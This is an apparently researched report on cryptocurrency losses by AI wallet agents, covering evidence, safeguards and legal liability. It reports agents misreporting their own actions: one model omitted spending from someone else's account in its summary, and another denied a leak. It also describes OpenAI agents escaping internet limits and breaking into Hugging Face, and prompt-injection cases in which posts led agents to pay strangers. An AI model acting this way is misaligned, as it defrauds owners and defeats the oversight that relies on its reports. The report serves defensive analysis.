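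Thieves can also exploit a contract that permits more than its owners intended, or change what it permits. Halborn (2026) lists both kinds among the largest thefts of May 2026. At Ekubo Protocol, a faulty check let an attacker take $1.4 million through existing spending permissions. At TrustedVolumes, anyone could edit the list of approved signers, so the attacker joined the list and approved orders worth $6.7 million. Check Point Research describes a thief who stole an administrator's key, gave himself the role needed for withdrawals, registered his own address as a valid destination and withdrew about $50 million. The contract was still enforcing its limits, but the thief had changed them to allow the withdrawal.

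Giving an agent a key gives it the power to pay but not permission for every payment, much as an employee with a company card can buy a car without being allowed to. If a signature were always authorisation, every theft with a stolen key would be an authorised payment. The argument that an owner who hands over a key accepts whatever the agent signs has some force for Lobstar Wilde, whose owner told it to do whatever it wanted with the money. Bankr takes a similar position on its wallets, which it says belong to whoever controls the X account.

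A system can sign a transaction without seeing its contents. The security firm Zellic found a flaw of this kind in Relay, a service that moves funds between blockchains. The system that held the keys received only a 32-byte hash, a short fingerprint of the transaction. An attacker could have taken a real Bitcoin deposit, claimed that it was worth much less, and obtained a signature. If the deposit was 1 bitcoin and the attacker declared 0.01, at most 0.01 would have been paid out, and the rest would have gone to a miner as a fee. Zellic wrote that Relay "signed exactly the transaction it was asked to sign".

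The common account of the wallet-agent losses is that the blockchain correctly recorded a payment the owner didn't want. This is true, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the network never checks whether the owner authorised a payment. It would also correctly record an unwanted payment made by a thief with stolen keys. To learn why an agent paid, an investigator needs other evidence.

### The ledger and the other evidence, case by case

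| Incident | What the ledger shows | What it doesn't show | Where the rest came from | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | The players' fees, and 13.19 ETH going to the winner | What the winner wrote | The public prompt and conversation log | Which model it was, and which part of the message worked |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | 55.5 ETH going to a stranger | Whether a model wrote the tip | The maintainer's statement, and posts by the agent that contradict it | Whether the intruder queued finished replies or prompts |
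| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | 52.4 million tokens going to a beggar, who sold them | Why the agent sent them all | The owner's report, written with access to the agent's files | What the agent read when it checked its balance |
| Owockibot, February 2026 | A payment of about $2,100, if the story is right | How the thief got the key | A reposted account | Almost everything |
| Grok's wallet, 4 May 2026 | 3 billion DRB going to the stranger's address | Who had asked for the payment | Bankr's statement, and X users' descriptions of a deleted post | The text of the post, and whether the membership token mattered |
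| 14 Bankr wallets, 19 May 2026 | Payments to the attacker's addresses | Who or what had asked for the signatures | A short company statement and victims' accounts | The cause and the total loss |
| OpenAI's model, June 2026 | A contract deployment that used someone else's test ether | That the account holder hadn't agreed | OpenAI's report, which draws on the model's log | The address and its owner |

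Freysa is the best-documented case because its developers designed the game for spectators. In most of the others, the missing evidence came from interested parties. Bankr, OpenAI, AIXBT's maintainer and Lobstar Wilde's owner were each explaining a failure of their own system. Their accounts may still be right, and some of their admissions were embarrassing, but outsiders can check their figures far more easily than their explanations.

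### What the ledger settles

The stranger who took Grok's tokens deleted the post and the X account but could not delete the record of the payment on Base, where anyone can look up the amount, the time and the receiving address. If it had been a bank transfer, only the two banks and their customers would have had the record.

The ledger resolves some disagreements that the press left open. AIXBT's account said that it had lost 30 ETH, and the ledger alone shows that this figure is wrong. The ledger could also settle what Lobstar Wilde's tokens were worth on paper when they left the wallet. The exchange contracts for the token are on Solana too, so anyone could multiply the price of the last trade before the transfer by the number of tokens.

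The AI Incident Database describes the transfer from Grok's wallet as "reportedly executed on Base". That caution is appropriate for the rest of the entry, but the transfer is the only claim that a reader could confirm in a minute by checking the blockchain.

The ledger also makes it possible to trace tokens. SolanaFloor reports, from ledger data, that the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes. But the ledger shows only transfers between addresses. It doesn't show who controls an address, and SlowMist's founder was making an inference when he attributed several addresses to the Bankr attacker. BeInCrypto doesn't explain how DRB holders got the personal details of the person who took Grok's tokens. A readable address name, like the one on the address that reportedly sent Grok the membership token, does little to identify the holder, because the holder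 can choose the name.

A public ledger can also expose a loss quickly, but only if someone is watching. People were watching Lobstar Wilde on Solana. Sepolia is just as public, but apparently nobody outside OpenAI noticed OpenAI's model spending someone else's test ether there.

### Three causes for the same 14 thefts

The breach affecting Bankr's users is the clearest case in which the blockchain record fits several explanations. The main ones are that someone tricked the agent, that someone stole keys, or that there was a fault at Privy, the custodian, or in the logins that lead to it.

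| Explanation | How the signature came about | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fooled the agent | The model ordered a payment, Bankr passed it on and Privy signed | The message and the model's output, in Bankr's records |
| Someone stole the keys | The thief signed without asking anybody | A payment with no matching request at Bankr or Privy |
| A custodian or login fault | Privy signed for someone posing as the user or as Bankr | Login and signing records at Privy and Bankr |

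In each case Base receives a transaction with the victim's address as the sender, an ordinary amount and a genuine signature. An investigator's opinion should therefore hardly move on seeing the transfers. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(transfers | fooled agent) / P(transfers | stolen keys)

and the fraction is close to 1, because either cause would produce the same transfers. Someone who thought stolen keys twice as likely as a fooled agent before looking at the ledger should still think so afterwards.

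Details of the transactions might slightly shift the odds between a fooled agent and a thief with copied keys. CryptoSlate mentions that Bankr's wallets can have their network fees paid for them. If Bankr normally paid these fees but didn't pay them for the 14 thefts, copied keys would become more likely. The timing could help too. Bankr paused transfers once it knew of the breach, so a theft after the pause can't have gone through its agent in the normal way. If the agent was fooled, each transfer should also come shortly after a message it read. Press reports of the breach don't make these comparisons, though anyone with the 14 addresses could make some of them.

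Bankr's own statements also provide little evidence of the cause. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Bankr warned the attacker could already have the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words from which wallet software can recompute the key, but a careful company would give that warning before it knew the cause. The Merkle writes that Bankr had confirmed a social-engineering attack, but the statement it reproduces doesn't mention one.

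### How reliable are agents' accounts of themselves?

In the cases so far, agents have been poor sources on what happened. AIXBT's account got the amount wrong and changed its story, Lobstar Wilde misstated the size of its intended gift, Owockibot reportedly denied a leak that had happened, and OpenAI's model left the spending out of its summary.

Grok gave a better account, because its claim that it had suffered a prompt injection agrees with Bankr's statement. Freysa's account on X reported the outcome correctly. The Block quotes its announcement that after 482 exchanges Freysa had "met a persuasive human". Judging by the log, the winner's method was closer to forgery than persuasion, since the winner imitated the operators and gave the payout function a false description. Someone on the team, rather than the agent, may have written the post.

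When an agent explains an earlier action, the model writes new text from its current context, without separate access to the process that led to the action. The explanation may be good if the original messages are still in that context, but otherwise it is little better than a guess.

Messages that ordinary code generates from a transaction are much more reliable because they describe what the software has just done, which is much easier to get right than a cause. Simulacrum's post about AIXBT's tip and Bankr's announcement of the DRB transfer both gave the right amount.

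Owners can get the cause wrong as well. When people began tagging Lobstar Wilde's owner, he suspected a prompt injection or some other exploit. He later published a different explanation, a lost session, which he could reconstruct because the crash had left an error message and a transcript file on disk. Without them, databases would probably have listed the case as another in which a stranger tricked an agent.

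### What a record of the inputs would add

A common reply is that agents should record what they read and did, as well as what they paid. Telt, a small project in which AI agents play poker against each other, argues that anyone should be able to audit the decisions of agents that handle money, and gives its players a permanent record of their actions.

A useful log would have an entry *e* for each run of the model, containing the full context, the output, any tool call and the identifier of the resulting transaction. To make later changes detectable, the software can link the entries with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

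h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1})

Each fingerprint covers its own entry and the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. The operator periodically signs the latest fingerprint and puts it on a blockchain, so nobody can rewrite the earlier entries after a theft without being detected. The log can stay private until there is a dispute. Even at 100 kilobytes a run, logs of the 7.5 million model runs in DX Terminal Pro would take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

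Such a log would have settled different things in different cases:

- For Freysa it would have added little, apart from confirming that the log Willison found is the winning conversation.
- For Grok's wallet it would have preserved the stranger's post, and researchers could then have tested whether the encoding was needed. That would have taken a log at xAI. A log at Bankr would have shown whether its software checked for the membership token.
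- For AIXBT it would have shown whether the model ran before the tip went out and, if so, on what text. To identify an intruder, the team would also need the dashboard's login records.
- For Owockibot it would have shown whether the model ever had the signing key in its context, and where it published it.
- For Lobstar Wilde and the OpenAI model, a log already existed. The owner and the company could settle most of the remaining doubts by publishing more of it.

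Investigators would have needed two logs to explain the thefts from the 14 wallets. If Bankr's log contained a tool call for each theft, the agent ordered the payments, and its context would show why. If the log contained no such calls, investigators could check whether Privy's signing records included the signatures. If so, that would point to a login or custodian fault. Otherwise, the valid signatures would point to a copied key.

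Chainflip, a service that swaps currencies between blockchains, had that kind of evidence after it lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the thief ran code on the computers that jointly held the vault keys, extracted the key shares and signed payments from the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. The signatures were valid, but Chainflip could say that its protocol had never requested them, which ruled out an error in the protocol's payment requests. Bankr's users have no comparable statement.

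A signature on a log proves that the operator's software produced the entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are complete or true. An operator with something to hide can leave it out from the start, and an intruder who controls the agent's software probably controls its log. Even an accurate log can mislead, as Bob's would if a dishonest router had changed his agent's call.

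Independent records help here. ETHGlobal's *ADVERSA*, a hackathon prototype, uses six agents to review code and runs their models in sealed hardware that issues a certificate with every response. The software checks the certificate before using the response, then stores the certificate on a blockchain. Such certificates, like the signed answers that Liu and colleagues propose, would probably expose a router's changes. They wouldn't reveal that a stranger's message had fooled the model, because the model's response would still be genuine.

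An agent that has its own signing key in its context would copy the key into every log entry, so a thief could get the key by stealing the log. The log should be separate from the agent's working memory. OpenClaw used one transcript for both, which is how a malformed tool call could stop Lobstar Wilde.

A log would not have stopped any of these payments either. Lobstar Wilde reread its old transcripts shortly before it gave its tokens away, and OpenAI's log went unread for three months. People usually open a log only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a loss, a person or program has to read the entry before the transaction is signed and be able to block it.

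## Which safeguards limit the loss when an agent is fooled?

A safeguard against a fooled agent has to work after the model has made the wrong decision. It can be a policy layer of fixed rules or a person who must approve the payment. Fixed rules can't check an agent's reason for paying, but they can limit how much it pays and to whom. Freysa, AIXBT and Grok's wallet together sent away about $328,000. A cap of $500 a day on each would have limited the first day's loss to $1,500 in total.

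### What the rules check

Suppose Bob gives his agent a policy with four conditions. The software signs a transaction *t* only if all of them hold:

recipient(t) ∈ R

value(t) ≤ L_payment

value(t) + spent_24h ≤ L_day

time(t) < T

R is Bob's allowlist, the two L's are his limits per payment and per day, spent_24h is what the wallet has sent in the past 24 hours, and T is when the agent's permission ends. The policy's inputs are the transaction, a clock and a running total. The model's context is not an input, so nothing a stranger writes to the model can change the policy's decision on a given transaction.

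A daily spending limit works better when it covers the past 24 hours rather than the calendar day. If the total reset at midnight, an attacker could take the full amount a minute before and again a minute after.

Calculating value(t) is harder than it looks. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the company's wallet for agents simulates each transaction and estimates how many dollars would leave the wallet. Swaps count as well as transfers, so swapping $10 of one token for ether and then swapping the ether for another token uses $20 of the limit. Counted this way, each of Lobstar Wilde's $300 gifts would have used $600, because the agent first bought the tokens and then sent them.

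Some limits count only certain currencies. Circle's *Custom policies* describes caps on USDC and EURC, the company's dollar and euro tokens. A transfer of 3 billion DRB would not have counted toward such a cap. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* gives an example rule that limits the ether sent in a transaction, and a token transfer normally sends none. Both companies also let owners list the addresses or contracts a wallet may deal with, and an owner whose agent holds memecoins needs that list more than the cap.

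Spending limits can also miss token approvals, which let another address, often an exchange's contract, collect an owner's tokens later. Circle counts the full approved amount at the time of approval, but warns that a spender can still use an older approval without passing through Circle's checks. MetaMask's limit doesn't yet count signed messages that grant such rights.

The policy can also include rules that don't depend on a price:

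- **Separate read and write rights.** Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes a read-only key, which lets an agent look up balances and prices but removes swaps, transfers and token launches. An agent with such a key can't pay anyone, however persuasive a message is.
- **A delay.** Bankr's allowlist has a cooldown period, presumably a wait before a newly added address can receive money. The owner then has time to notice an address that somebody else added.
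- **Confirmation.** The software holds the payment until the owner approves it.
- **A second signer.** The custodian or contract won't move the money without another person's signature, so an attacker gains nothing by skipping the software that asks for approval.

### Where a rule sits and who can remove it

The same rule can be strong or weak depending on where it runs.

| Where the rule sits | What enforces it | What an intruder must control to remove it |
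|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Code or a settings file on the agent's machine | That machine |
| The custodian | The custodian's software, before it signs | An account that may edit the policy, or the custodian itself |
| A smart-contract account | The network, which runs the contract's conditions | The owner's key, a right to change the contract, or a flaw in it |

*x402 Agent*, from the custody company Fireblocks, documents a program that lets an agent pay for web resources. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The program combines rules at the custodian with checks in the agent's software. Fireblocks recommends a dedicated account with a small balance, payments only to expected addresses, a limit of about $1 per payment, and hourly or daily caps. Above a threshold, a designated person approves the payment on a phone.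 Any change to the policy should require two people. These rules run on Fireblocks' side, so they hold even if someone takes over the agent's machine.

The checks in the agent's software are a second line of defence, but the confirmation setting is weaker than its name suggests. When it is on, the payment tool returns a preview and signs only if it is called again with a value that means "confirmed". The model makes that second call, so a fooled model could confirm its own payment unless the program around it stops to ask a person.

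A fooled model is usually less able than an intruder to get around safeguards because it can use only the tools it has. It can't loosen a rule unless someone has given it a way to. According to Binance's *Security settings*, an agent can look up its daily limit, but only the owner can change it, in the Binance app. At Coinbase, an access key can edit policies only if it has a separate right to do so.

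MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two settings. Guard Mode, the recommended one, enforces allowlists and a daily limit, and prompts the owner about anything outside them. Beast Mode drops the allowlists and the limit but still prompts the owner about transactions that look malicious or risky. Switching to Beast Mode needs the owner's approval, so an attacker who controls the agent can't remove the restrictions alone. Switching back to Guard Mode takes effect at once.

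The approval request still has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. Circle confirms policy changes with a code sent to the email address used for the agent's session, and MetaMask sends some owners an approval link by email. An agent that can read that mailbox could approve its own request. Email access is common enough for this to matter, and the OpenClaw agents that Zhao and colleagues attacked had it. MetaMask also offers approval in its phone app, which avoids the problem.

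According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the two modes apply only to wallets whose keys MetaMask keeps on its servers. Owners who supply their own key get more control over it but lose the allowlists and the limit.

The starting settings differ a good deal between products:

| Product | Before the owner changes anything | How the rules can be loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Bankr | $500 per payment and per day, to any recipient | On Bankr's website |
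| Circle agent wallet | 100 USDC a month | With a code sent by email |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet, Guard Mode | Allowlists apply, and the owner sets a daily limit at the first transaction | With the owner's approval by phone or email |
| Coinbase policy engine | Refuses any request that no rule accepts | With a key that may edit policies |

Coinbase's default is the safest because it refuses any transaction the owner forgot to account for. Bankr's $500 limit is high for an account whose owner never intended to make payments.

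### Permissions that expire

Most wallets give whoever controls them permanent access to all their funds. Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) argues for keeping savings and spending money in separate wallets. The spending wallet would have a spending limit, a list of allowed destinations and a time window, and permission to spend from it would end with the session.

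An owner can limit the loss by giving the agent its own wallet. The TON blockchain's documentation describes wallets with two keys. The agent's key can spend, while the owner's key can withdraw the funds and replace or disable the agent's key. Because the agent can spend everything in its wallet, the balance is the only limit on the loss, and the documentation advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to risk.

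That advice works only if the owner decides how much is in the wallet. Grok's and Lobstar Wilde's wallets both filled up because strangers sent them tokens and traders paid them fees. Nobody had decided that Grok should hold $174,000 worth of DRB. A daily limit avoids this problem because it stays the same as the balance grows.

The other way is to leave the money in the owner's wallet and lend the agent a limited right to it. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* standardises the request. Suppose Bob's agent needs up to 1 ETH for the next hour:

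1. The agent's software sends Bob's wallet a request that names the network, the agent's own address, the amount and the expiry time.
2. The wallet shows Bob the request. He approves or rejects it, and if the request permits changes, the wallet can alter the amount to suit him.
3. The wallet returns a reference to the permission and the address of a contract that manages such permissions.
4. The agent signs with its own key and sends its payment to that contract, which passes it to Bob's account.

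The agent never has Bob's key. If a stranger fools it, Bob can lose at most 1 ETH, and nothing once the hour is over. He can also cancel the permission earlier.

The standard covers how software asks for a permission but leaves enforcement to each wallet, and it says that users must ultimately trust their wallet's software. It leaves most types of permission to later standards. An allowance like the one in the example limits how much can be spent and for how long, but not who receives the money. The standard makes an expiry time optional, though MetaMask's *Wallet Client actions reference* lists it as required.

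Support for these permissions is uneven so far. TokenPocket offers them to AI agents, according to its *EIP-7715 Account with permissions*, while Fireblocks says it can't sign the kind of delegation they rely on. Coinbase has a simpler version in its own wallets for agents, which cap spending per session and per transaction, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*.

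### The case for not trusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, gives the general argument for such rules. Operating systems treat every program as possibly hostile and check its requests, and the paper argues that agents need the same treatment. The model may propose any action, but separate code must check each one against a policy that the model can't change.

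The policy should block a forbidden payment whether it came from a stranger's message, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. That suits wallet agents because agents can go wrong without being attacked. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens by mistake, and nobody attacked OpenAI's model.

The paper proposes three mechanisms and is frank about how unfinished each one is.

**Separating instructions from data.** Database programs send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such division. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to keep instructions and data apart, so they want the other mechanisms as well.

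Under **least privilege**, each part of a system should have only the rights its task needs. Phone apps have fixed jobs, so their developers can list the necessary rights in advance. An agent's job changes with every request, so somebody has to translate each one, such as "pay Alice when she finishes the work", into a formal rule. By the paper's standard, a translation is correct if the request and the rule agree on every possible action. In the notation used earlier for contracts, the permitted set C must equal the authorised set G. This is stricter than C ⊆ G because the rule must also allow everything the owner wants. The paper concedes that nobody can check this directly, since ordinary language is ambiguous.

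**Information flow control** labels each piece of data with its source and restricts how the data can be used later. If it had protected Grok's wallet, the stranger's post would have carried an "untrusted" label, Grok's translation would have inherited the label, and Bankr would have refused to make a payment based on text with that label. This extends the remedy for a confused deputy to text that passes through a model.

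Nobody can tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the safe assumption is that the output carries every label of the input. An agent that reads one reply on X would then be untrusted for the rest of the session and couldn't pay anyone. The owner could allow exceptions, but each exception is a new decision that an attacker can try to influence.

The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, none of them on a cryptocurrency wallet. It finds a failure of information flow in all eleven and argues that its principles could have prevented them. However, the researchers chose the cases and made this argument in hindsight, and nobody reran the attacks against a system built on those principles. The small *Proof-Gated Signing* experiment gives the argument some support, because only checks outside the model refused the deposit into a fake bridge.

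### Could better models make the rules unnecessary?

Some hope that developers can instead train models to recognise manipulation, which would spare owners the drawbacks of rules. The experiments described earlier give this some support. The 2026 models resisted most attacks outside group chats, and fine-tuning protected a small model against nearly all the false memories in one test. But training didn't help when the software labelled strangers' messages as the user's. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly all single attempts, but was fooled in most cases within a hundred.

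Training can't replace a limit, mainly because attackers can try repeatedly. If one message succeeds with probability *p* and the agent can lose at most *L* dollars a day, one attempt costs the owner *p* × *L* on average. Training lowers *p*, and a policy lowers *L*. When attempts are free and unlimited, the daily loss approaches *L* however small *p* is. A lower *p* still helps because the attack takes longer, which gives the owner more time to notice.

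A well-trained model might also be able to judge whether Alice finished the work, which fixed rules such as an allowlist can't do. The position paper acknowledges this and recommends robust models in addition to the rules. It disagrees with people who rely on training about which of the two should be the last line of defence.

Another objection is that very capable agents will break out of any enclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared software package service to get around the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no attacker directing them. The paper attributes the escape to a badly built enclosure, which let requests leave through the package service without a proper check. That is a fair reading, but almost any escape can be described afterwards as a missing check. The argument would be stronger if its proponents could show in advance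 that an enclosure has no missing checks. A signing service that handles only payments is much easier to check than a network full of general-purpose software, so the paper's position is more convincing for wallets than for agents in general.

### Replaying the incidents against four rules

The table below asks what four rules would have done in the known cases:

- a limit of $500 a day
- an allowlist of recipients
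- confirmation by the owner
- a refusal to act on payment orders that arrive in public messages

It is reasoning from the published accounts and not a test. Nobody has rerun these incidents with the rules in place.

| Incident and amount | $500 a day | Allowlist | Owner confirms | No orders from public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, $47,316 | At most $500 a day | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
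| AIXBT, about $106,000 | At most $500 a day, if the dashboard couldn't change it | Stopped, on the same condition | Stopped, if the request went somewhere else | Stopped, if Simulacrum applied it |
| Lobstar Wilde, about $40,000 when sold | Stopped | Stopped | Probably stopped | Probably no effect |
| Owockibot, about $2,100 | At most $500 a day, if a contract enforced it | Stopped, if a contract enforced it | Stopped, if it needed a second key | No effect |
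| Grok's wallet, about $174,000 on paper | At most $500 a day, if it counted DRB | Stopped | Stopped, if the request didn't go through X | Stopped |
| 14 Bankr wallets, at least $150,000 | At most $7,000 a day, if the thief went through Bankr | Stopped, on the same condition | Stopped, on the same condition | Unknown |
| OpenAI's model, test ether | No effect | No effect | Perhaps | No effect |

The allowlist limits losses best, but it would have ended most of these projects. Freysa could never have paid a winner, AIXBT could not have tipped strangers, and Lobstar Wilde could not have given tokens to people who begged for them. Refusing public orders would have ended Simulacrum's whole service, which carried out transactions written in posts.

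Nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so a confirmation request sent to a phone or a website would have gone unanswered and the tokens would not have moved. If Bankr had asked for confirmation in a reply on X, Grok might have said yes.

Lobstar Wilde's owner would probably have rejected the gift if the approval request had shown its value as "$250,000", but after approving a dozen ordinary gifts, he might have approved one shown as "52.4 million LOBSTAR". Refusing public orders wouldn't have helped, because the beggar gave no order and the agent chose to make the gift itself.

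A limit or allowlist in Owockibot's own software would not have stopped the thief, who had the key and didn't need the agent. Keeping the money in a contract account could have restricted what the leaked key was able to do. OpenAI's model paid from a stranger's account, so a confirmation request would have helped only if it had shown whose account was paying.

Under the default limit that Bankr now documents, the 14 Bankr wallets could have lost at most $7,000 in a day, but reported losses are more than 20 times that. Either the limit did not exist yet on 19 May, the owners had raised it, or the attacker got around Bankr's software. The last possibility would fit stolen keys, but the evidence is weak because Bankr's support page is undated.

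### What the rules leave open

An agent restricted to an allowlisted exchange can still make bad trades. In the earlier example of a planted report, the attacker made about $5,650 after fees from an agent that spent $10,000 in a thin market. If the agent could spend only $500 a day, the attacker would make about $70 from a successful attempt and still lose about $200 on a failed one. To break even, the attacker would need nearly three attempts in four to succeed, instead of one in 30. But the limit applies to each wallet, and a planted report can reach many agents. If twenty agents each spend $500 on the same rumour, the attacker again makes $5,650. A list of permitted tokens, such as Binance's option to trade only verified ones, works better here because the attack needs a small market.

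Small payments also add up. If the owner takes *d* days to notice, the loss can reach about

L_day × d

A daily spending limit slows a theft, but someone still has to check the transactions. With a limit of $500 a day, a thief would need 95 days to empty Freysa's pool and almost a year to empty Grok's wallet. Few owners would fail to notice a theft for that long, but OpenAI took 91 days to find out what its model had done, and at that rate a thief could have taken $45,500 in that time.

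People approve requests without reading them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among its basic principles, and advises designers to assume that users will misunderstand prompts and that administrators will set policies too loosely. Software can also register an approval that the user never gave. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, started certain tasks when it registered a click, without checking that the user had made it. The security firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake the click and have the assistant read the user's email. In a wallet, a similar flaw could make a payment look as if the owner had confirmed it.

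An outside event can give an agent more rights without any change to its policy, as may have happened when Grok's wallet was given a membership token. CryptoSlate recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities. A simpler rule is that nothing a wallet receives can loosen its limits.

How much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's work. A cap of $1 per payment would not hinder an agent that buys data at a cent a time. An allowlist would repeatedly block a trading agent that moves between new tokens every hour, and its owner would probably switch the list off. Grok had no payments to make, so a ban on all payments would not have hindered it.

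Bankr offered much of the protection needed, but made it optional. Its safety guide already described read-only keys in April 2026, before both of the May thefts, but they were off by default. The recipient allowlist, the block on arbitrary contract calls and the switch that pauses all transactions are also off until the owner turns them on, according to Bankr's current support page. Grok's wallet had no owner who knew there were safeguards to turn on.

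## Who bears the loss when an agent is talked into paying?

So far the loss has mostly stayed with the wallet that paid, unless the recipient returned money or a company offered to cover it. The published accounts of these incidents mention no criminal charge, lawsuit or ruling against anyone who talked an agent into paying. The closest court cases concern trading programs that follow fixed rules, and one ended in an acquittal in November 2026.

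### How the losses were settled

| Case | What became of the money | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | The winner kept $47,316 | The announced rules of the game |
| AIXBT | No recovery reported | The recipient |
| Lobstar Wilde | The recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000 | The recipient |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | The recipient returned 80% | Pressure from DRB holders, by their account |
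| 14 Bankr wallets | Bankr promised to reimburse everything | Bankr |

Freysa's players had paid their fees knowing that one of them might take the pool, so nobody had a claim to the lost money. In the other cases, the outcome depended on whether someone was willing to pay. The 20% of Grok's funds left for discussion was worth about $35,000 at the price on the day of the transfer. Reports of the Bankr breach, including BeInCrypto's, don't show whether Bankr has paid its users.

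The network has no operator who can refund a payment, so according to CryptoSlate, any recovery depends on counterparties, public pressure or law enforcement.

Exchanges that hold their customers' funds can help an owner most, because they can freeze a thief's deposit and usually know who the customer is. Some token issuers, including Circle, can also block an address from moving their tokens, but nobody can do that with ether. A thief who sells through a pool of smart contracts deals with no company. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes, and a sale that fast leaves an owner little time to alert anyone.

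Courts work more slowly. They can order a known person to repay, or order an exchange to freeze an account and name its holder. They can't move the tokens themselves, so an order against an unknown person has little effect if the funds never reach a company that can freeze them.

### Does the payment bind the owner?

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert defines an agent as somebody with authority to act for another person or an organisation, and adds that AI agents are clearly not people. American agency law also distinguishes programs from people. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of case law that judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, an owner can't blame the program as if it were a disloyal employee.

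Statutes on electronic agents also suggest that the owner bears the loss. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If a planted report leads an agent to buy a worthless token from a seller who knew nothing about the report, the purchase probably binds the agent's owner, who could otherwise keep the agent's good trades and disown the bad ones.

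The argument is much weaker when the deceiver receives the money. The person who took Grok's tokens gave nothing in return, so there was no bargain to enforce. Even when there is a bargain, ordinary contract law usually lets a deceived party undo it. Similarly, under the agency law that applies to human agents, an outsider can rely on an agent's apparent authority only if the outsider reasonably believes that the owner allowed the act. Someone who poses as an administrator to get a payment can hardly believe that.

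Lobstar Wilde's gift raises a different question, because nobody deceived the agent about its balance. Many legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake, but it's unclear whose mistake counts when a program pays. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this question in Quoine v B2C2, decided in February 2020. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's exchange, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority ruled against Quoine. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, they looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote and ran the software.

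That test works for a program whose author chose its prices in advance, but it fits a language model badly, since no programmer decided that Lobstar Wilde would give away 52 million tokens. The owner had also told the agent to do whatever it wanted with the money, which would help the recipient in any dispute.

### Is it fraud to deceive a bot?

In the United States, wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or pretence that could influence the victim's decision. United States v. Peraire-Bueno tested how this requirement applies to automated traders. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from the operators of "sandwich" bots, which look for a large pending purchase, buy just before it and sell just after it at the higher price.

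BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes the method. The brothers ran a validator, a computer that takes turns proposing Ethereum's next block, and placed eight lure purchases when its turn came. They then sent a faulty signature to a relay, a go-between that keeps a block's contents secret until the validator commits to publishing it. The relay didn't check the signature properly and revealed the bots' trades. The brothers swapped their lure purchases for large sales, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

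Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury failed to agree (Insurance Journal, 2025). She acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she found that the lure transactions contained no promise to the bots. She also found that the faulty signature didn't count, because the relay never checked the false fields and so wasn't influenced by them. She relied on a 2025 decision that overturned Avraham Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction for taking more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a crypto lending and trading service. Prosecutors have appealed that decision.

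The prosecution had a reasonable case. Blockworks explains that prosecutors named the bots' operators, not the bots, as the victims. At a hearing before the acquittal, prosecutors argued that nearly every step was a trick. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the operators had testified they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. The defence answered that the brothers had broken no terms of service, because the software had none.

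The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, has taken a broader view of deception, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal*. The court held that spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, is fraud because an order represents an intention to trade. By the same reasoning, a lure transaction might also be deceptive, though the Seventh Circuit's rulings don't bind Clarke, who sits in New York.

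Prosecutors may have an easier case when someone fools a language model, because the deceiver often uses words. A message that falsely claims to come from an administrator is an ordinary misrepresentation, and so is a planted news report. The order that Grok decoded is harder to classify, because an instruction to send tokens isn't true or false. Prosecutors could argue that the stranger used Grok to tell Bankr, falsely, that the wallet's controller wanted the payment. Unlike the relay, Bankr's software acted on what it received.

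Under English law, a defendant cannot rely on the argument that no person was deceived, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement. The winner of the Freysa game has a better defence, because the operators had invited players to say anything that might work.

Giving the money back afterwards wouldn't undo a fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed exchange FTX. The court held that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, even if he meant to repay it. Returning 80% of Grok's funds may still have made a prosecution less likely by reducing the harm.

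Deceiving an agent might also be unauthorised access to a computer, which the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits. This would be the natural charge in the AIXBT case if someone did break into the agent's dashboard. It fits the theft from Grok's wallet less well. The stranger only posted on X, which anyone with an account may do, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing legitimate access isn't "exceeding authorised access" under the act. But only the controller of Grok's account was supposed to order payments from its wallet, and the stranger found a way to do so. Clarke's acquittal of the brothers doesn't settle this, because Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she expressly left open whether they had committed crimes that prosecutors hadn't charged.

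### Who owned Grok's wallet?

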